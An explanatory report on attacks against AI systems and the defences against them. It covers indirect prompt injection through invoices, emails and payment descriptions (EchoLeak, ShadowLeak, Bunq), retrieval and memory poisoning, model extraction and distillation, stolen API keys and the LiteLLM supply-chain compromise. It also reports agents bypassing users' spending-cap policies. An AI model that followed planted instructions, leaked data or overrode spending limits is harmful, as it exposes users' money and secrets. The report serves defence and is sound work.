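A shop that lets a language model set its prices has a similar problem. *Market Signal Injection* (Lee and Park, 2026) simulated two competing firms with pricing agents, and added a sentence to one agent's market data falsely saying that demand was weakening. It measured average profits on a scale where 0 is the normal competitive level and 1 is the level the firms would reach by acting as a monopoly. With Google's small Gemma-9B model, the average fell from −0.15 to −3.84. Under the simulation's demand formula, profit is zero at about −1.9, so on average the firms were losing money. The rival received no false text, but it could see the lower prices and respond to them.

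Other models reacted less, and a model's size did not reliably predict how strongly it reacted. Changing only the format of the prices sometimes raised profits. The attacker would also need a way to add text to a rival's data, perhaps through a company that supplies market reports. Lee and Park don't claim that anyone has done this.

Attacking a recommendation system usually takes only fake accounts. Suppose a shop recommends whatever buyers of a kettle most often buy with it. Of 200 kettle buyers, 10 also bought a water filter, more than bought any other product. If a seller creates 20 accounts and uses each to buy the kettle and a certain mug, the shop will recommend the mug instead, because 20 buyers have now bought it with the kettle. Researchers call this a shilling attack. If the shop later trains a model on the purchases, the attack is also data poisoning.

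Shilling is older than language models, but the models give attackers new ways to do it. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks that rewrite product descriptions to influence recommenders that read text, and others that use language models to write fake reviews or imitate customers. *The Like Trap* (2026) extends the idea to AI agents that read recommendations.

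### How a decision changes the next data

The mug may still be recommended after the fake accounts stop buying it, because some real customers see the recommendation and buy the mug, and their genuine purchases count in its favour.

In a simple model of this feedback, each 1% error in the data leads to decisions that add a further *g*% error. An initial error *d* then grows to

*d*(1 + *g* + *g*² + …) = *d*/(1 − *g*), if *g* is between −1 and 1.

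If *g* is 0.5, the error doubles. If *g* is −0.5, the decisions counteract the error and reduce it to two-thirds of its original size. If *g* is 1 or more, the error keeps growing until something else stops it.

Markets have both kinds of feedback. Wang and Saxena's second study simulated a stock with a true value of $100 and "value traders" who bought whenever the price fell below that. It also included AI agents that each held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. A large sale by an outsider pushed the price down 9.2%. With 400 agents that behaved like DeepSeek's model, which often sold when prices fell, the drop was 17.3%. The value traders' buying then brought the price back.

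In the simulation, a fake headline alone could start a crash if enough agents traded on it. Without agents, the headline moved the price by 0.1%, but with 300 or more, the price fell at least 5% in every run. Timing also mattered. The price fell by about 9.6% with 400 agents, which held only 120,000 shares between them, but by just 2.6% when another simulated seller sold that many shares over ten minutes. When each agent ran on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs. The simulated stock was also thinly traded. In a market five times as deep, a crash required about 1,500 agents, all trading the same stock on the same model's decisions.

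Customers don't use less electricity when a forecast is too low, so the next day's readings show the true demand. But an error can carry over for some hours if the model uses its own predictions as inputs for later ones.

### Independent sources, limits and halts

Adding a sensor that the attacker can't reach helps only if the system is set up to trust it over the others. Suppose two meters falsely read 12 and the control centre adds a third that correctly reads 10. The estimate is 11.33, the mismatch is 1.63, and the alarm goes off. A common next step is to discard the reading furthest from the estimate, which here is the correct one. The two remaining readings then agree exactly on 12. The operator would have to protect certain meters and give them priority when readings conflict.

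News has the same difficulty. In the market simulation, agents that waited for a second source ignored the fake headline. But when the check failed for half of 400 agents, as it might if another outlet copied the story, the market still crashed in 88% of runs. Checking the source's name would not have helped in 2013, because the tweet came from the Associated Press's own account.

Plausibility limits catch crude errors, but an attacker can stay within them. A change of 4°F, for example, looks like ordinary weather. Lee and Park required prices to stay between $1.00, the cost of the product, and $2.50, and to change by no more than 15% a round. Within those limits, a price of $1.47 can still fall to $1.00 in three rounds, leaving the firm no profit. In their tests, the limits reduced the damage, but much of it remained. Deleting the commentary from the data removed the effect entirely, though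 a real business might lose useful information that way.

Trading halts work only if they trigger early enough. US exchanges pause trading in a large stock when its price stays at the edge of a band, which the simulation set at 5% around the average price of the previous five minutes. This pause never triggered in 300 simulated fake-headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the average fell along with the price. A faster rule, which froze the agents' orders after an unusually sharp fall within one minute, cut the average drop from about 9.6% to 1.1%. It also caused 0.6 to 2.4 false alarms per calm hour for the two models that traded at such times. Stop-loss orders, which sell automatically after a certain loss, made the falls much larger because each wave of sales triggered the next. In 400 of 450 runs with these orders, the price fell by more than half.

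Electricity operators can't pause demand while they check their data, so they need a substitute for any reading they reject. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for false meter data and repairs it using a similar, clean period from the same customer's history. Against two kinds of attack, the system scored above 0.91 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. Detection and repair took 8 milliseconds on average, within the 16 that the relevant standard allows. The repair removed up to 83% of the error in the attacked data. But a false alarm during a real heatwave could make the system replace a true rise in demand with more typical figures, and the operator might then schedule too few generators.

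## Hidden instructions and planted documents in AI assistants

The trading agents that sold shares on a fake headline were doing what their operators had asked, but with false information. An attacker can also write text that gives a language model new instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts these instructions in an email, document or web page that an assistant will read for someone else. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), an early account of the problem, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on systems including Microsoft's Bing Chat and argued that it lets attackers affect an assistant's users remotely.

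### Why a model can't keep data and instructions apart

Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the database a command with blanks in it and sending the data separately, so the database never treats what a customer typed as part of the command. This fix isn't available for a language model, which receives instructions and data in one sequence of tokens. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give some parts more authority than others, but training only makes the right behaviour more likely. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) adds that software can't check ordinary language against a fixed format, the way it can check a date or an account number.

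A rule to ignore every instruction in a document wouldn't work for Wexcombe's invoice agent, because an invoice is itself a request for money. The agent has to act on some of what it reads, so an attacker only needs to make a harmful request look like a normal one.

### One invoice, step by step

Suppose a fraudster emails Wexcombe a $9,600 invoice in the name of its office furniture supplier. Below the total, the fraudster has written an instruction in white text on a white background for any software that handles the invoice to skip the purchase-order check.

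The agent's software opens the accounts mailbox, converts the invoice to plain text and adds it to the model's input. The conversion discards the colours, so the hidden sentence looks like all the others. If the model follows that sentence, it calls the payment tool with the amount and bank account from the invoice. The payment is under the $10,000 limit, so the software makes it. The agent then reports that it has paid the week's invoices. The furniture company never sent this invoice and has no reason to complain, so Wexcombe might not discover the loss until someone checks the accounts.

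An attacker could steal data the same way. The agent can't send email, but every payment carries a reference that the recipient can read. A hidden instruction could tell the agent to pay a $1 invoice and put another supplier's bank details in the reference.

The security company Blue41 found a similar weakness at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) explain that an attacker only had to send a customer €0.02 with instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could show a convincing phishing message inside the bank's app. This was a test with no real victims, and Blue41 sells protection against such attacks.

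### False documents without instructions

A document that contains no instructions can still mislead an assistant if it is wrong. Suppose a customer's letter to Wexcombe wrongly states that the lender charges no early-repayment fee on accounts opened before 2020. If an employee later asks the document assistant about the fee and the assistant retrieves the letter, it may present the claim as Wexcombe's policy.

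To choose passages, a typical retriever turns the question *Q* and each stored text *T* into lists of numbers and computes

score(*Q*, *T*) = Sim(*f*(*Q*), *g*(*T*)),

where *f* and *g* produce the lists and Sim measures how alike they are. The *k* texts with the highest scores go into the language model's input. A planted text therefore has to score well enough to get in, and then lead the model to the attacker's answer. These aims can conflict, since a copy of the question would score very highly but contain no answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, got round this by joining two pieces of text, one to match the question and one to make the false claim.

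In one test, researchers planted five texts for each question they wanted to control in a collection of 2,681,468 genuine texts. The system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time, even though the attacker couldn't read the collection or send queries to the retriever or the language model. Five texts are about 0.0002% of that collection, but the share hardly matters because the retriever returns only a few passages. If it returns five, five good fakes can take every place. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reduced the number to one text per question and reported better results than earlier attacks.

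The attacker's main difficulty is predicting the questions. At five texts per question, controlling the answers to 100 questions would take 500 texts. The language models in the 2024 tests, such as GPT-4, are old. Newer ones may be better at comparing conflicting sources, but that wouldn't help when every passage they receive comes from the attacker.

Filters that look for instructions will miss these texts, which contain none. Zou and colleagues also tried rewording and a check for unnatural language, and found both insufficient. Wexcombe could more simply answer questions about its policies only from a folder that customers can't add to. If a false document did get in, deleting it would end its effect, whereas a model trained on false data would need retraining.

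### EchoLeak and other flaws in real products

EchoLeak, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found it in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral describe how the attack got past several defences.

The attacker sent an employee an email with no malware in it. The email passed Microsoft's prompt injection classifier because its instructions were worded like an ordinary request to the recipient. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. The email contained instructions for Copilot to put the most sensitive details into the web address of an image and include that image in its answer.

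Copilot's software removed outside links from answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. The employee's chat window then tried to load the linked image automatically, which would send the address, and the secrets in it, to whoever ran the site. A browser rule was meant to block unapproved sites, but the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, so the attacker routed the image through that service. The employee didn't have to click anything, and the email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it.

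Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published it on June 11. Reddy and Gujral's title calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit. It did affect a real product, but Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5.

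*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier flaw in Copilot, from February 2024. The attack also began with an email and hid inbox data in a link, but the victim had to click the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, would have been harder for a company to detect. Hidden instructions in an email could make the tool search a connected Gmail inbox and send what it found to the attacker. The tool sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the theft might leave no trace in the victim's browser or the employer's security logs. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after researchers reported it.

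Willison (2025) wrote in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products. They rely on a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta", which Wexcombe's invoice agent also has: access to private data, exposure to text from attackers, and a way to send data out.

### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

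Many assistants save facts about a user and apply them in later conversations, so a single planted sentence can have a lasting effect. Microsoft (2026) found businesses using this to promote themselves through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Each button opened the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to store advertising copy.

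Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this type from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software for making the buttons was marketed as a way to improve the chance of appearing in AI answers.

This is good evidence that companies are trying the technique. It is much weaker evidence that the technique works, because Microsoft didn't report how many assistants saved the text or changed their recommendations. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and some behaviour that people had reported earlier no longer occurred when Microsoft tested it. However, the count is based on emailed links, so it leaves out buttons that people found only by browsing.

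The buttons can also get around defences that separate users' instructions from documents, because the planted text arrives as the user's own message. An assistant that ignored every instruction in web pages could still save it to memory. Users can look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise, but they have to know to check.

### Attempts by criminals

Criminals have begun to target agents too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) lists prompt injection among opportunistic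 attacks and names as targets LiteLLM, which connects programs to AI models, and the personal agent OpenClaw.

A trap on a website shows that somebody hoped to steal money, but not that any agent paid. Public reports describe fewer confirmed losses than attempts. Few attacks may have worked, or successful ones may have gone unnoticed, because an attack can leave the victim with a normal-looking answer and no trace in the company's logs.

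*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One team did so by poisoning an agent's memory.

### How often injections succeed

The security company Gray Swan ran a large public competition with AI developers and government institutes to measure how vulnerable AI agents are to hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, attackers had to use a fake marketing email to make an assistant mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer.

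Of all attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The attackers knew more than most criminals would, including the conversation so far and the exact action they had to cause. But each had only one message, and an attack that did harm but left a clue usually didn't count as a success.

Anthropic publishes prompt injection results for its own models. The table adds figures from the company's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, as cited by VentureBeat, and from its June report on Claude Fable 5, as cited by Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog.

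| Model | Task | Attempts | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (lowest of 13) | Competition scenarios | Average per attempt | 0.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (highest of 13) | Competition scenarios | Average per attempt | 8.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer's screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
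| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, against attacks that adapt | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, against attacks that adapt | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |

The task can matter more than the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but often failed when it had to operate a computer through its screen. The tests also differ. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 but has a higher attack success rate in coding, probably because it faced stronger attacks.

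The number of attempts matters just as much. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 200, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Even at 0.5%, the rate for the best model in the competition, it would be 63%.

Real attempts aren't fully independent, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. At 17.8% per attempt, eight independent attempts would have a 79% chance of at least one success, but the attacks on Opus 4.6 took 200 attempts to reach that level. The formula therefore probably overstates what an attacker gains by repeating similar attempts on one target. Even so, successes against every model in the competition kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so the attackers weren't running out of ideas.

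The Fable 5 figure of 0.41% is harder to interpret. If it is the share of single attempts that worked, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed 56% of the time. The model is far safer if the figure is instead the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked.

A fraudster can test Wexcombe's invoice agent much more cheaply than its fraud scorer, since an email costs almost nothing. But the fraudster would learn little from a failed attempt, and 200 strange invoices in one mailbox might attract attention. Sending one to each of 200 companies that use the same agent would be less conspicuous.

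### Training and filters

Developers reduce the risk by training models to ignore instructions that come from documents and by adding filters that scan incoming text for injections. Suppose Wexcombe's agent follows the instructions in 1% of the malicious invoices it reads, and a filter blocks 90% of malicious invoices before they reach it. If the two defenses fail independently, 0.1% of attempts succeed, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts drops from 87% to 18%. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because wording that looks harmless to the filter may also look legitimate to the model.

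An attacker who can study a filter can write text that gets past it, as the EchoLeak email did. Many published filters have failed adaptive tests, in which attackers keep adjusting their text to the defence. Filters can also block legitimate emails. If one wrongly stopped 1% of 5,000 legitimate emails a month, Wexcombe's staff would have to check 50 emails by hand each month.

Reddy and Gujral suggest putting tags around text from outside the company and telling the model never to follow commands inside them. This takes little work, but the tags are more text in the same sequence, so the defense still depends on the model's training.

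### Designs that limit what the text can do

Another approach is to accept that some injections will succeed and limit what they can do. The simplest version removes one part of Willison's trifecta. Amazon did this when it stopped its business assistant, Amazon Q, from displaying links in answers, which closed a route for stealing data. Microsoft reportedly gave customers an option to keep outside communications away from Copilot in some situations. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that Copilot may then miss relevant information.

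CaMeL, a more elaborate design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses two language models and an ordinary program. At Wexcombe, the first model would see only the employee's request, such as "pay this week's invoices". It would write a fixed plan to read each invoice, find the purchase order, compare the amounts, and pay the account on file if they match. The second model would read the invoices, but it would have no tools and could only return values such as a supplier's name and an amount. The ordinary program would carry out the plan, track where each value came from, and check the values against Wexcombe's rules before using any tool. One rule might be that a bank account number must come from the supplier database, not from an email.

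Under this design, the white text on the $9,600 invoice can't change which steps the system takes. The plan already includes the purchase-order check, and the second model can't remove it or call the payment tool. This protection works however cleverly the attacker words the sentence, but it depends on the plan and the rules, and it doesn't ensure that the information is true. The hidden text could still make the second model return a false amount, which would go through if the rules allowed that much difference from the purchase order. A false entry in the supplier database would also defeat the protection.

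The design is less useful for work in which the next step depends on what a document says. Wexcombe couldn't tell such an agent to read a customer's letter and do whatever the customer reasonably asks, because the agent has to make its plan before reading the letter. If a supplier really did change banks, the agent would have to stop and ask an employee. Someone also has to write and maintain the rules, and employees who approve dozens of exceptions a day may start approving them without reading them.

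A spending limit is a much lighter restriction, but it works only if the agent can't change it. When researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten leading models, nine bypassed users' policies to lift a spending cap, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). Wexcombe's $10,000 limit should therefore be in the payment software, where no output from the model can alter it. The software should also apply the limit to the day's total, because otherwise ten invoices for $9,600 each would all pass.

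## Copied models, stolen keys and compromised AI software

Attackers can profit from an AI system without changing any of its answers. A competitor can copy a model by sending it enough questions, and a thief with a stolen API key can use a paid model at the key owner's expense. The system keeps working normally, so the victim may not notice.

### Solving for a model's weights

Some models give away their weights in their answers. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed this for logistic regression, a common type of classifier. It combines *d* inputs into a sum and turns the sum into a probability:

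*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d *x*_d + *β*.

Anyone who sees the exact probability can reverse the last step, because

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *s*.

Each query therefore gives one linear equation. The unknowns are the *d* weights and *β*, so *d* + 1 suitable queries are enough to find them all.

Suppose Wexcombe's scorer had only two inputs, the amount in thousands of dollars (*x*₁) and the number of earlier payments that day (*x*₂), and told the customer the exact score. An attacker makes three payments over two days:

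| Payment | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Score *p* | ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000, first of the day | 1 | 0 | 0.1192 | −2.0 |
| $1,000, second of the day | 1 | 1 | 0.1824 | −1.5 |
| $2,000, first of the day | 2 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1.0 |

The first and third rows give *w*₁ + *β* = −2 and 2*w*₁ + *β* = −1, so *w*₁ = 1 and *β* = −3. The second row then gives *w*₂ = 0.5. If the attacker had never made a second payment on the same day, *x*₂ would always have been 0 and *w*₂ would have stayed unknown.

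The attacker can now test frauds on the copy without risking a payment. Wexcombe sends scores of 0.5 or more to an analyst, and *p* is below 0.5 whenever *s* is below 0. A first payment just under $3,000 will pass, and so will a second just under $2,500. A substitute model trained on the target's answers can be used the same way, but it is less exact.

Wexcombe's customers see only whether a payment went through, and monthly retraining would soon make a copy of its model out of date. A company that sold fraud scores to shops through an API would be more exposed, because a criminal could sign up as a shop.

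Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy a two-class logistic model, and never more than 113. On Amazon's service, they copied a larger model in 70 seconds with 650 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. They had trained the target models themselves, in their own accounts. They needed 11,125 queries to copy a small neural network with 2,225 unknown weights almost perfectly.

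The researchers needed another method to copy decision trees, which have no such equations to solve. The services returned a confidence figure that usually differed from one branch to the next, so the researchers could change one input at a time and see when the result came from a different branch. They used 1,150 queries to copy a tree trained on German credit data.

A copied model can also expose the people in the original's training data. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to copy a face-recognition model well enough to reconstruct recognisable images of all 40 people it was trained on. Attacking the original directly would have taken about 800,000 queries.

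Recovering a model's weights by solving equations takes one to four queries per weight, according to *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model-stealing attacks. The attacker must also already know the model's structure. At that rate, a language model with 100 billion weights would take at least 100 billion queries, so people who want to copy a language model usually copy its behaviour instead.

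### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends questions *q* to an existing model *T*, the teacher, and trains a new model, the student, on the answers. The student's weights *θ* are those that minimise

Σ ℓ(*θ*; *q*, *T*(*q*)).

Distillation is ordinary training, except that another model supplies the correct answers. The new model has different weights from the original and learns only the behaviour that appears in the original's answers to the questions it was asked. Developers often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but Google's terms forbid anyone to distil Gemini without permission.

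In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. Gemini normally shows users a summary of its reasoning, and the prompts were meant to make it write out the full version. The range of questions suggested that somebody wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google detected the campaign as it happened and reported that it had protected the full reasoning. It blamed unnamed companies and researchers around the world for such campaigns.

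Anthropic reported much larger campaigns in September 2026 and attributed them to seven Chinese AI developers. It gave volumes for five of them. The daily averages in the table are calculated from Anthropic's totals, and the first two assume activity on every day of the period.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
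| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two companies got their material less directly. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to run a service that gave customers access to American models, apparently to collect their exchanges with those models.

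These totals don't show how many training examples each company gained. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. The attributions are also based on Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic competes with all seven companies.

Most of the campaigns targeted Claude's written reasoning, which is more useful for training than an answer alone. Alibaba added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning. Another developer tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Zhipu wanted Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills but had less success. It gave up and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which its staff thought had weaker safeguards.

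Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. This exposed some businesses' data to Anthropic. For example, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company sent internal code and working passwords to what they thought was Moonshot's Kimi, and Anthropic received them.

### What a stolen key is worth

Developers who can't access a model in their own name may use fake accounts, stolen cards or stolen API keys. This demand helps support a criminal market. According to Anthropic, a thief can resell a key or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and those attacks will appear under the owner's name. If someone stole the key to Wexcombe's document assistant, Wexcombe would get the bill. Its supplier might also suspend the account for hacking, which would shut down the assistant.

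In spring 2026, one hacktivist attacked European political parties and media organisations for a month using only stolen keys. The hacktivist's software searched public software packages for keys and spread its requests across the keys it found, so that the traffic blended in with the owners'. Extortionists linked to the ShinyHunters group used one victim's key for about three weeks. Stolen keys also supply underground AI services, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. One of these services, Xanthorox, claimed to have its own model but relied on commercial ones.

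GTG-50020 is Anthropic's label for a Russian-speaking criminal who misused its models. The criminal used to target hotel booking and financial technology companies, and once tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for 26 gigabytes of stolen data. The criminal then moved on to the AI industry and attacked an AI vendor's evaluation sandbox, a supposedly isolated system for running automated tests. GTG-50020 planted instructions that made the sandbox reveal the keys it held, including the vendor's working keys for several AI providers.

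GTG-50020 immediately switched to the vendor's keys to continue attacking the vendor and other companies. The criminal then used the same infrastructure to try the same method against about thirty AI companies in about four days. Anthropic didn't report how many of those companies lost keys. The criminal said the goal was to reach an unreleased Claude model, and more than a dozen attempts to do so failed. The keys came from Anthropic's customers, and GTG-50020 never got into Anthropic's own systems.

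GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, sold discounted access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

### How one package reaches many companies

Few businesses write all the software that connects them to AI models. LiteLLM, a free package, lets a program call more than 100 models through one interface. A company can also run it as a gateway, a server that handles all its AI requests and holds the keys for every provider it uses.

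Developers usually install LiteLLM from PyPI, a public repository of Python software. They get the newest version unless they specify another. Packages that depend on LiteLLM can also install it automatically, so a company may be running it without having chosen it.

A criminal group called TeamPCP exploited such connections in 2026. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) describes a cycle in which the group put malware in a developer tool, stole its users' credentials, and then used the credentials to corrupt tools that those users published.

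On March 19, TeamPCP released a malicious version of Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. TeamPCP also corrupted 75 of the 76 version labels on a Trivy add-on for GitHub, where developers store and build their code, according to BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026). Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy to a worm on npm, the main public store of JavaScript software, and then to Checkmarx KICS, another security scanner.

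LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to check their software, and they believe this is how the attackers got in. On March 24, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, bypassing the usual release process. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address made to look like LiteLLM's own. PyPI blocked the versions after about 40 minutes. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* reports that the malware kept starting new copies of itself until the victim's machine crashed, a mistake that helped expose the attackers.

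Three days later, attackers added malicious code to two releases of Telnyx, another Python package. According to another LiteLLM *Security Update* (2026), on May 11 researchers found a worm they called "Mini Shai-Hulud" in more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, including Mistral AI's. Krebs links the Shai-Hulud worm to TeamPCP, but the worm's source code appeared online that month, so other criminals could have used it.

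Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that its incident responders helped numerous victims of the thefts, and that TeamPCP made money from the stolen credentials by partnering with ransomware and extortion groups. *Shai-Hulud hackers* (Cluley, 2026) names OpenAI among the companies hit. On August 26, Australian police charged two men with a total of 14 offences, according to *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026).

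The scale of the campaign is less certain. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) puts the number of compromised organisations at more than 1,000, and *Police Arrest Two Alleged TeamPCP Members Linked to Shai-Hulud Attacks* (Waqas, 2026) puts the number of exposed credentials at more than 500,000. *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (OECD, 2026) reports more than 2,500 organisations for LiteLLM alone, but that figure comes from an AI-generated summary and may include organisations that installed the package but lost nothing.

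Trend Micro concluded that the campaign wasn't aimed specifically at AI. The order of events supports this, since the attackers started with a security scanner and reached LiteLLM because LiteLLM's developers used the scanner. But LiteLLM was unusually valuable to the attackers because it is a gateway that holds many keys.

### The second LiteLLM compromise

After March, LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their release system and began signing their software images. On October 21, an unidentified attacker used that system to publish another malicious version.

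*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May 27, when the company accidentally published the master key to an experimental system for running AI agents. Staff quickly noticed and replaced the file, but never cancelled the key. On October 10, the attacker used the key to enter the system and found a token (a string that works like a password) that gave full control of the company's GitHub account. The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens and searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI models.

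Releases normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in the company's office. That week, the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang acknowledges that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway.

The malware stole cloud credentials and AI keys, according to Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026). It was available on PyPI for about an hour and 40 minutes, and for an hour longer as a ready-made software image. LiteLLM (2026) confirms that its own system built and signed the release, so a signature check would not have caught the malware.

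### Coarser outputs and query monitoring

The simplest defence against equation solving is to return less precise scores. If the two-input scorer rounded to one decimal place, the three payments would score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The attacker would then calculate the limit for a first payment as about $2,630 instead of $3,000. The copy would be wrong, but the attacker could still use it to avoid an analyst by making slightly smaller payments.

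Returning only a decision, without confidence figures, protects a model better. Tramèr's team then needed up to 100 times as many queries to copy a model, although their copies still agreed with the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs. Anthropic similarly shows only a summary of Claude's reasoning, but DeepSeek found a way to recover the full text.

Monitoring queries can reveal distillation, but it is unlikely to catch someone copying a small model with 41 queries. Attackers can also easily avoid per-account limits by spreading their queries across many accounts. On Alibaba's busiest day, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges, or about 860 each. Xiaomi's accounts averaged only about 13 a day. A daily limit of 500 exchanges per account would have stopped much of Alibaba's traffic but probably little of Xiaomi's.

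Anthropic therefore looks for signs that accounts belong to the same organisation, and asks users it suspects to prove their identity. These measures don't always end a campaign. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba switched to another group.

### Short-lived keys and pinned versions

Keys that expire quickly are less useful to thieves. The October attacker used LiteLLM's master key 136 days after the company had published it, so even with a 90-day limit the key would have expired by then. Short-lived keys give much less protection while malware is still running on the victim's computer. Anthropic describes one program that kept sending thieves new logins after the victim had reset the old ones.

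In November, LiteLLM's developers stopped signing releases with a stored key, so attackers have one fewer key to steal. This change alone would not have prevented the October attack, because the attacker controlled the official release system.

A company can also pin its dependencies, which means installing an exact version of each package instead of the newest. Customers who used LiteLLM's official image in March were safe because it pinned its packages. Pinning a fingerprint of the file itself is safer than pinning a version label, because labels can be altered, as happened with Trivy.

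Pinning doesn't help a company that chooses a malicious version when it updates. Waiting a week before installing any new release would have protected Wexcombe from both LiteLLM attacks, since each lasted less than three hours. This relies on somebody else finding the malware within the week, and in March a bug in the malware made it easy to find. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so Wexcombe would need a quicker way to check and install those.

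## AI-assisted phishing, impersonation and payment fraud

A criminal who wants Wexcombe's money may find it easier to deceive an employee who can make payments than to attack its AI systems.

Suppose a fraudster wants to steal $480,000 from Wexcombe. They look up its staff online, pick an accounts manager, and learn that the chief executive is away at a conference. The manager then gets an email in the chief executive's name about a confidential purchase, followed by a phone call in the chief executive's voice. The manager sends the money, and the fraudster has to move it before the bank can recall it.

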